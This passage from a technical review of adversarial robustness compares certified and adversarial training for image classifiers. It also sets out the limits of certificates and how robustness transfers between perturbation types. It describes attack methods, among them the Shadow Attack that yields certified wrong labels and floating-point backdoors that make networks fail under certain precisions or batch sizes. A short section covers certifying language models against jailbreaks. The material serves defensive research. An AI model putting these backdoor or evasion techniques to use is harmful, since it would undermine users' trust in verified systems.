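| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 7.29% | 3.78% | 3.67% | 23.56% | 6.15% |

IBP is almost 11 points behind PGD training under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 1.6 points ahead at 24/255. There, its average certified accuracy is also higher than the PGD-trained networks' average AutoAttack accuracy, so a better attack couldn't reverse the ranking of these networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, IBP is behind even at 24/255.

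IBP's lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10 narrows or disappears in some comparisons. With a shorter schedule of 30 epochs, the same seven-layer network trained against ten-step PGD reached 16.03%, less than a point below IBP. At 16/255, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 22.29% for a PGD-trained PreActResNet-18, slightly above IBP's 21.72%.

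None of these networks is much use at 24/255, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The IBP network misclassifies more than three quarters of the images even when there is no attack.

### How interval penalties prevent catastrophic overfitting

Pure IBP training uses no attack, so catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to PGD during one-step adversarial training, cannot occur in it. De Palma and colleagues tested whether adding a weaker interval penalty to one-step training would also prevent it.

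One of their penalties is Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss:

loss = (attack loss)^(1−α) · (IBP loss)^α

This is useful for deep networks, where the IBP loss can change by many orders of magnitude during training. Suppose the attack loss is 0.5 and α is 0.02. An IBP loss of 10¹⁶ gives a combined loss of about 1.06, and an IBP loss of 10⁴ gives about 0.61. Each tenfold reduction in the IBP loss lowers the combined loss by 4.5%, so tightening the intervals remains worthwhile throughout training. MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted sum of the two losses. A weight small enough to stop an IBP loss of 10¹⁶ from dominating the sum makes the IBP term negligible once that loss falls to 10⁴.

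ForwAbs needs less compute because it tracks only the widths of the intervals. It starts with the width of the perturbation set, 2ε for each input, and multiplies the widths by the absolute values of the weights in each layer. It ignores the ReLUs, which can only make an interval narrower. The training loss is the attack loss plus λ times the total width at the output.

In the small network with ε = 0.2, each input has a width of 0.4 and each hidden unit a width of 0.8. ForwAbs gives an output width of 1.6, while IBP gives 1.4 because the second ReLU cuts off the negative part of its interval. ForwAbs needs one extra forward pass, and IBP needs about two.

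Both penalties limit how much the network's units can vary within the perturbation set. Catastrophic overfitting requires the loss to bend sharply within that set, and narrower intervals tend to leave less room for such bends. They don't rule it out, because the intervals often remain far too wide to prove anything.

The next table gives results for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the 160-epoch schedule. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs both use N-FGSM, the noisy one-step attack, to find their training examples.

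| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 24/255 | Clean, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 57.46% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 23.03% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 30.15% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 49.31% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 39.99% |

At 24/255, both penalties prevent the collapse and give better AutoAttack accuracy than five-step PGD, but they greatly reduce clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues tuned them for AutoAttack accuracy alone and note that other settings could give a better balance between clean and AutoAttack accuracy. When they timed training on a shorter schedule, an epoch of Exp-IBP took slightly less time than one of five-step PGD, and an epoch of ForwAbs took only slightly more than one of N-FGSM.

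The penalties don't work reliably in every setting. On SVHN at 12/255, adding MTL-IBP's penalty to N-FGSM caused catastrophic overfitting in a PreActResNet-18 that did not show it without the penalty. On CIFAR-100, all the interval penalties did clearly worse than ELLE, which directly encourages the network to be close to linear within the perturbation set.

### Why published comparisons disagree

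Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which family is empirically more robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows four comparisons. All the accuracies are under AutoAttack except CTBench's SABR figure, which was measured with the attacks built into a verifier.

| Comparison | Network | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues | Small residual network | 32.5% (FAST-IBP) | 30.2% |
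| CTBench | Seven-layer CNN | 36.1% (SABR) | 35.9% |
| Melis and colleagues | Seven-layer CNN | 36.7% (AD-CERT) | 42.0% |
| De Palma and colleagues | Seven-layer CNN | 38.4% (Exp-IBP) | 40.1% |

Certified training does better only where the adversarially trained network is weak. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, N-FGSM alone, with a single attack step, reached 37.76%, more than either family achieved in the first two comparisons. De Palma and colleagues point to inconsistent schedules and optimisers in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' comparison. CTBench penalised the absolute size of the weights in adversarial training too, whereas De Palma and colleagues used weight decay, which is more commonly used to limit robust overfitting.

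Accuracy under attack also depends on what the training is tuned for. Published networks trained with expressive losses and tuned for certified accuracy have at most 36.50% AutoAttack accuracy on this task. De Palma and colleagues obtained 38.44% by lowering Exp-IBP's α to 0.005. Interval bounds then certified none of the test images, so at that setting Exp-IBP is an empirical defence that uses a loss from certified training.

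The ranking also depends on the network's depth. De Palma and colleagues compared three architectures on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, using the 30-epoch schedule. Exp-IBP was about two points behind ten-step PGD on the PreActResNet-18 and 1.5 points behind on the seven-layer network. On a five-layer network, both had about 15.3%. The intervals start out much wider on a larger network, and narrowing them reduces accuracy more.

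At small radii, the published evidence favours adversarial training, even when the training attack is weak. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a one-step method without an interval penalty had 74.46% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 69.33% for the best published network trained with an expressive loss. Most results that favour certified training come from MNIST or from large radii on CIFAR-10, with small networks and long training schedules.

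### Generated training images

Much of the recent progress in adversarial training comes from generated images. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model. They tested it with 40-step PGD at 8/255.

| Share of generated images | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
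| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The generated images raised accuracy under attack by about 17 points, and training on them alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, so the gain is probably larger than it would be for a convolutional network.

Lipschitz networks also benefit from generated images, which raised BRONet's certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes. The norms and architectures differ, so we can't conclude that either family gains more.

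Extra training images may help IBP-trained networks less at large radii. They mainly help a network that fits its training images much better than new ones, and the IBP loss makes even the training images hard to fit.

The two families can also be compared on ℓ2 changes when both use large networks and generated images. ViT-L/2 has 97.0% clean accuracy and 86.1% AutoAttack accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. The clean accuracies differ by about four points and the robustness figures by about 30. Some of the robustness difference may come from loose certificates.

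### A design that targets both measures

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to improve certified and empirical robustness in one network. Their design, HyCAS, combines convolutions that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with random projection filters and random noise in the attention mechanism. The whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, which provides the certificate.

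Dhar and colleagues report better results than earlier certified and empirical defences on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without a loss of clean accuracy. The largest gains were on medical images, where certified accuracy improved by up to 7.3% on chest X-rays and empirical robustness by up to 3.1% on photographs of skin lesions.

HyCAS's certificates cover ℓ2 changes, while its empirical tests use ℓ∞ attacks, so the certified and empirical figures don't bound the same quantity. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes equally, an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers a change of less than one brightness level per value, while the usual ℓ∞ attack can change each value by up to eight levels. The network's randomness also makes the empirical results harder to trust, as with diffusion-based purification.

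## What does a certificate leave uncovered?

A certificate for one norm, such as HyCAS's ℓ2 certificate, gives only a weak guarantee for another, because the two norms' balls have very different shapes when an image has thousands of values.

### Converting between norms

Suppose a verifier proves that the prediction on a CIFAR-10 image stays the same for every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole change into one of the 3,072 colour values. Changing a single value by 0.032 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.032 and falls outside the proof, so the proof implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031. The proof also covers some much longer changes, with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 when every value moves by 8/255.

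The reverse conversion is also weak. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ certificate of only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. No better conversion holds for every network. A particular network may be more robust than the conversion implies, especially if its training covered several norms, but this needs a separate proof.

The table gives the sizes of some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The shifted image is dark (0.2) on one side of a vertical edge and bright (0.8) on the other. The image that loses its colour starts as a uniform brown, with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and all three become 0.6.

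| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within ℓ∞ 8/255? | Within ℓ2 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value changes by 9 levels | 9/255 | 0.035 | No | Yes |
| Every value changes by 3 levels | 3/255 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Every value rises by 26 levels | 26/255 | 5.7 | No | No |
| The picture shifts by one pixel | 153/255 | 5.9 | No | No |
| The picture loses its colour | 51/255 | 7.2 | No | No |

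Shifting an image by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but it replaces each pixel's value with its neighbour's, and at an edge the two can differ by most of the brightness range. Rotation has the same effect, since turning a 32 × 32 image by 5 degrees moves the midpoint of each side by about 1.4 pixels.

A larger ball doesn't solve the problem. Covering the one-pixel shift in the table would need an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, and at a radius of 0.5 the ball around every image already contains the same uniform grey image.

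### Movements, patches and words

A certificate for rotation can instead define the perturbation set by the angle. As the angle varies from −5 to 5 degrees, each pixel takes a range of values, and the box formed by these ranges contains every rotated image. Any verifier that accepts boxes can try to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. The box also contains images that combine pixel values from different angles, so the proof is easier if the verifier splits the range of angles into many small intervals and handles each separately.

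The MetaRoom benchmark uses such boxes for camera movements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an annual contest for verifiers. Its networks sort pictures of indoor objects into 20 classes, and its boxes come from a detailed 3D scan that shows how every pixel changes as the camera moves. The three best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

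A patch attack lets the attacker set every pixel in a small square to any value, like putting a sticker on an object. A verifier can let the pixel values under the patch range from 0 to 1 and keep the rest fixed, but it needs a proof for every position of the patch. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

Voting gives a simpler patch certificate. Suppose a classifier looks separately at 32 overlapping vertical strips of the image, each four pixels wide and wrapping round at the edge, and casts one vote per strip. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips. Switching one vote from the leading class to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so no patch of this width can overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. The proof relies only on counting votes, so it works for any network, but each vote has to be based on a narrow piece of the image.

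For text, the perturbation set can be a list of allowed word substitutions. If ten words each have five allowed forms, the sentence has about 9.8 million versions. Networks that process text represent words as vectors, so a verifier can enclose each word's alternatives in a box instead of checking every version.

The contest's safeNLP benchmark does this for whole sentences. It rewords each sentence by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing it with a language model. An existing network, Sentence-BERT, converts all the versions into vectors, and the benchmark takes the smallest box that contains them. A small classifier must then give every point in the box the same label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

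These proofs cover only rewordings whose vectors fall inside the box, so they may not cover a new paraphrase. A box also contains vectors that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be failures that no user could cause by typing.

### Certificates for language models

Large language models are harder to certify because no natural norm measures a change in a prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise is not well defined on discrete text. It proposes randomised ablation, which removes random parts of the user's query but leaves the developer's instructions and the chat format unchanged.

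In a basic form of ablation, the guarantee comes from the votes that the attacker can't change. Suppose a query has 100 words, each vote uses a random ten of them, and the attacker may replace three. About 73% of the random selections contain none of the replaced words, so those votes stay the same. Even if all the other votes switch, a decision with at least 78% of the votes keeps its majority. The calculation assumes that the attacker adds no words. It also requires countable outcomes, such as "refuse" or "comply", because free-form answers rarely match word for word.

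In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify language models against synonym substitution. They argue that earlier certificates based on deleting words are loose because those methods don't check whether the altered prompts keep their meaning. Their method groups the altered prompts by meaning and filters out noisy ones before computing the certificate. They report larger certified bounds and less computation than earlier methods.

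Other guarantees for language models address different threats. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning. A model can withstand nearly all random changes and still fail on one that an attacker chooses. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text and to an agent's choice of tools, but against an attacker who alters the training data, not the prompt.

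### Certificates on wrong labels

A prediction can have a valid certificate and still be wrong. Certified accuracy does not count these predictions as successes, but the user of a deployed classifier has no correct label to check them against.

Suppose a classifier labels an incoming image "ship" and certifies that every image within distance ε of it gets the same label. If an attacker made the incoming image by changing a clean image by at most ε, the clean image is also labelled "ship", so the attack did not change the label. If the change was larger than ε, the certificate does not cover the clean image.

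Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, use such larger changes to produce misclassified images with strong certificates. Their Shadow Attack sets no norm limit, but penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in the perturbation, large shifts in average colour, and differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels. These penalties favour smooth changes in brightness that look like natural shading. To attack a smoothed classifier, they lower the average loss for a wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns most copies to that class.

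The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for the attacked images with their wrong labels.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
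| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images get larger certificates for their wrong labels than natural images get at every noise level. On ImageNet this holds only at σ = 0.25, and the difference is small. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image to save computation, so a full search might find larger radii. Salman and colleagues' adversarial training for smoothed classifiers didn't stop the attack either. With that training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones.

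The attack also works on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. For eight large CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it produced a wrong label with a certificate for 32.7% of images on average. The same networks gave a correct label with a certificate for only 28.8% of natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that all these certificates are technically correct, but they refute the idea that a certificate indicates an untampered image or a correct label.

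### Changes inside the ball that alter the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that a change inside the perturbation set can alter the true class of an MNIST image at the larger radii in common use. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

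| ℓ∞ limit | Class changed, automated | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A CROWN-IBP network from Zhang and colleagues had 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

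The proof is valid, but here it guarantees the wrong behaviour, because a classifier that gives one label to a ball containing both a 3 and a 5 must mislabel at least one of them. A classifier that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most 12% on the 50 hand-altered digits, so a higher score at this radius partly measures error.

Adversarially trained networks have the same problem. On images from the successful automated changes at radius 0.3, a network trained with PGD at that radius never agreed with people, while an undefended network agreed on 33%. Training with small rotations and shifts as well as ℓ∞ noise improved agreement, but at large radii these networks still did worse than an undefended one.

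A better distance measure is hard to find. If a measure always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, anyone with one labelled example per class could classify every image perfectly by choosing the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

The problem is probably smaller at the radii used for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. They also cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. The usual limit of 8/255 is well below that, but De Palma and colleagues found an advantage for IBP at 24/255, which is very close to it.

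### Rounding errors

Most robustness proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when a computer works from left to right, because that format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors from sums whose computed value depends on the number format or the order of operations. They took an MNIST network from Wong and Kolter and added a few units that use these sums to detect the format or order and switch the network to wrong answers. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy with a batch size of 1 and 98.11%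 with a batch size of 10, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

None of the eight tested verifiers reliably detected the precision backdoor. All eight also missed the hardest order-based backdoor, although none of the tested hardware and software settings triggered it. Exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

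These networks need a malicious designer, but in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found inputs that contradict an exact verifier's claims about an ordinary pretrained network. Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate the true margin, which leaves some room for rounding error, so they might seem safer.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) presents a certifier that was proved correct, but leaves some floating-point issues open. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether its certificates hold under floating-point execution. He found false certificates on all three networks tested, at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none at the standard radii with ordinary 8-bit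 images.

He then altered the weights of the MNIST network, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases much of the useful signal. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but some certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii became false.

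| Network | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could have missed others, so these counts are lower bounds. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a network with trusted training but a serious one for weights from an unknown source.

In outline, Murray's repair requires the logit margin to exceed L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact network, plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted and takes milliseconds per image. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements in double precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified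 Python.

For verifiers that propagate bounds, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations in deployment and having the verifier follow the same order and rounding rules. *TAO* (2025) notes that some software libraries give reproducible results, but they are noticeably slower and take more engineering work. Randomised smoothing avoids part of the difficulty because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with rounding errors. But the theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

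### Bugs in verifiers

A programming error can also make a verifier's results wrong, even when its algorithm is correct. In the 2023 verification contest, the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the reported proofs later turned out to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides test cases with known counterexamples to expose such errors. The researchers trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each perturbation set, and used adversarial training to keep predictions correct elsewhere. They kept a case only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each found a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that claims to prove any of these cases robust must have a bug.

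Three verifiers produced false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two share a software library that assumed the window of an average-pooling layer always moves by its own width. On networks where it didn't, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou failed on transformers and on a network with tanh units, and the reasons remain unclear. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs for plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, the kind that most published ℓ∞ certificates cover.

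The annual contest adopted the idea in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every case in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result on the new version of the benchmark and NeuralSAT had eight. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases with one error, Vibecheck solved 3,108 with none, and NeuralSAT solved 2,637 with 94. These error counts overstate the number of false proofs because they include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it.

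The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the set. If the network's output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

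Tests like these can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. One stronger remedy is to have the verifier output each proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the contest. Another remedy is to prove the verifier's own rules correct, which *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates with a tool called ProveSound.

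### Do attack-based figures avoid these limits?

Supporters of certification can reply that readers know most of a certificate's limits in advance, because the norm, the radius and the assumption that labels stay the same are part of the claim. An AutoAttack figure at 8/255 concerns the same ball, relies on the same assumption about labels, and gives no more information about shifts, rotations or lost colour. It also depends on how well the attack searched. AutoAttack would have counted all 206 of Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples as robust inputs, although they had designed the networks to defeat attacks.

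This reply is weaker for rounding errors and software bugs. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the deployed network on it, so empirical robust accuracy remains an upper bound even when the attack's code is faulty. Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the verifier is sound and correctly models the deployed network's arithmetic. Attacking certified images is a useful check because a single success proves that a certificate is false. Melis and colleagues run AutoAttack before the verifier, which removes any false certificate that AutoAttack could expose, but not one whose counterexample is as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench.

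## Does a network made robust to one family of perturbations resist the others?

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a certificate each apply to one perturbation set, usually a ball in a single norm. An attacker may use another kind of perturbation, so researchers test how much of the robustness transfers. They train a separate network against each perturbation family, then attack every network with every family.

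They also report union accuracy, the share of test images on which a network resists all the families tested. It can't exceed the accuracy for any single family, and it can be much lower. If a network resists ℓ1 changes on 60% of images and ℓ∞ changes on 60%, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets of images overlap.

### Transfer between norms

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained MNIST networks against one norm at a time and ran several attacks per norm on 1,000 test images. They counted an image as robust for a norm only if every attack in that norm failed.

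| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

Robustness transfers fairly well between ℓ1 and ℓ2, but hardly at all to or from ℓ∞. The network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations does no better under ℓ1 attacks than the undefended one.

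The perturbation sets help explain this. An ℓ1 limit of 10 lets an attacker turn ten black pixels completely white, while ℓ∞ training at 0.3 never changes any pixel by more than 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves all 784 pixels by 0.3 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, more than four times the limit used in ℓ2 training.

On CIFAR-10, robustness transferred partially. Tramèr and Boneh limited ℓ∞ perturbations to 4/255 and ℓ1 perturbations to 2000/255, or about 7.8. The ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained network had 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. An undefended network had 0% under both.

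These figures don't establish that ℓ1 training transfers better in general, because a smaller ℓ1 limit or a larger ℓ∞ limit could change the comparison. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested each family at six or seven sizes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks covering three norms and two other families. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others. This pattern held at every size for which ℓ∞ training was useful, so it doesn't depend on one particular pair of sizes.

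### Gradient masking can look like transfer

The MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had little resistance to ℓ2 perturbations, though testing with PGD alone would have suggested otherwise. Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, it kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The Boundary Attack, which uses the network's decisions but not its gradients, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

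Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the network's first layer. Some of its units compute roughly ReLU(α·(x − 0.3)), where x is the brightness of a pixel and α is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so these units stay at zero. An ℓ2 attacker can raise the same pixel to 0.8 and activate them. But their gradient is zero until the pixel passes 0.3, so it can't guide PGD towards the larger change that would help.

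A network's robustness depends on the perturbation family, and its measured robustness also depends on the attack algorithm. Testing whether robustness transfers to another family requires gradient-free attacks, even when PGD works well in the norm used for training.

### Rotations and distortions

Robustness transfers even less between ℓ∞ noise and rotations and shifts of the image. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against ℓ∞ noise had about 9% accuracy under these movements, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. The network trained against the movements had about 83% accuracy under them, but 0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

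Kang and colleagues used an elastic attack, which shifts pixels by small amounts that vary smoothly across the image. Training against strong elastic distortions improved accuracy under such distortions but reduced it under all four other families: perturbations bounded in the three norms and changes to the coefficients used in JPEG compression. Training against weak elastic distortions didn't have this effect, so a test at a single strength could have missed it.

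The elastic attack is also harder to optimise. Kang and colleagues gave it 100 steps in testing, twice as many as the other attacks, and still weren't confident that it found the worst distortion. A better search could lower the elastic figures, but it wouldn't remove the harm to the other families.

### A setting in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

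- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- Each of x₁ to x_d comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

For example, let p₀ = 0.9, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02. Any one of the weak features x₁ to x_d is almost useless for guessing the label. But their sum has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

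In the theorem, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every number by up to 2η, here 0.04, and an ℓ1 attacker can change the numbers by up to 2 in total. Two simple classifiers then have the following accuracies.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Sign of x₁ + … + x_d | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum by 400 but can barely move x₀, while the ℓ1 attacker can reverse x₀ but can shift the sum by only 2.

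A cleverer classifier might try to combine both sources of evidence. The proof shows that this can't work:

1. Take an input with label +1 and lower each weak feature by 2η. Now x₀ looks as it does in class +1, and the weak features look as they do in class −1.
2. Take an input with label −1 and reverse the sign of x₀, which is an ℓ1 change of 2. Again, x₀ looks like class +1 and the weak features look like class −1.
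3. The two kinds of altered input have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Whatever share of them a classifier labels +1, it is right about one kind exactly as often as it is wrong about the other.
4. The same argument holds with the two labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%.

The average accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. These two attacks don't depend on the classifier, and an attacker who adapts to it can do at least as well.

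A second theorem covers ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, with x₀ now drawn from a normal distribution around y. The input numbers form a grid, and a rotation or shift can move x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier can ignore the positions where x₀ might land and rely on the weak features, but ℓ∞ noise can reverse those. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

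Neither theorem shows that the same trade-off holds for natural images. The data model has one strong feature and many weak ones, and the perturbation limits are just large enough to reverse the evidence from each kind. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They also describe other settings of the model in which a classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks if it is non-linear. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a milder trade-off, since the ℓ1-trained network resisted attacks in both norms on 53.1% of the images.

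### Training on several families at once

Combining two specialised networks doesn't solve the problem. An ℓ1 attack can make the ℓ∞ specialist misclassify an image that the other network classifies correctly, and the combined system then needs a way to choose between their outputs. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained single networks on attacks from all the families, using two strategies. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attacked image causes the largest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them equally.

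Adversarial training against several families of perturbations requires a fast attack for each one. PGD is slow for ℓ1 because the steepest step in that norm changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack instead changes a chosen percentage of the values in each step, typically between 0.5% and 20% during training on CIFAR-10.

The next table compares union accuracy with the accuracy of the weakest specialist, the lowest that any specialised network reached on its own family. A single network could match this figure only if training for several families did not reduce its accuracy on any of them and the same images were robust to all of them.

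| Dataset and families | Weakest specialist | Union, "avg" | Union, "max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞ and movements | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and movements | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

The max strategy does slightly better on all four tasks. It falls five to eight points short of the weakest specialist on three of them, and 19 points short on the fourth, MNIST with three norms. Gradient masking explains part of that larger gap, because the network again learned thresholds that made the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training look weaker than they were.

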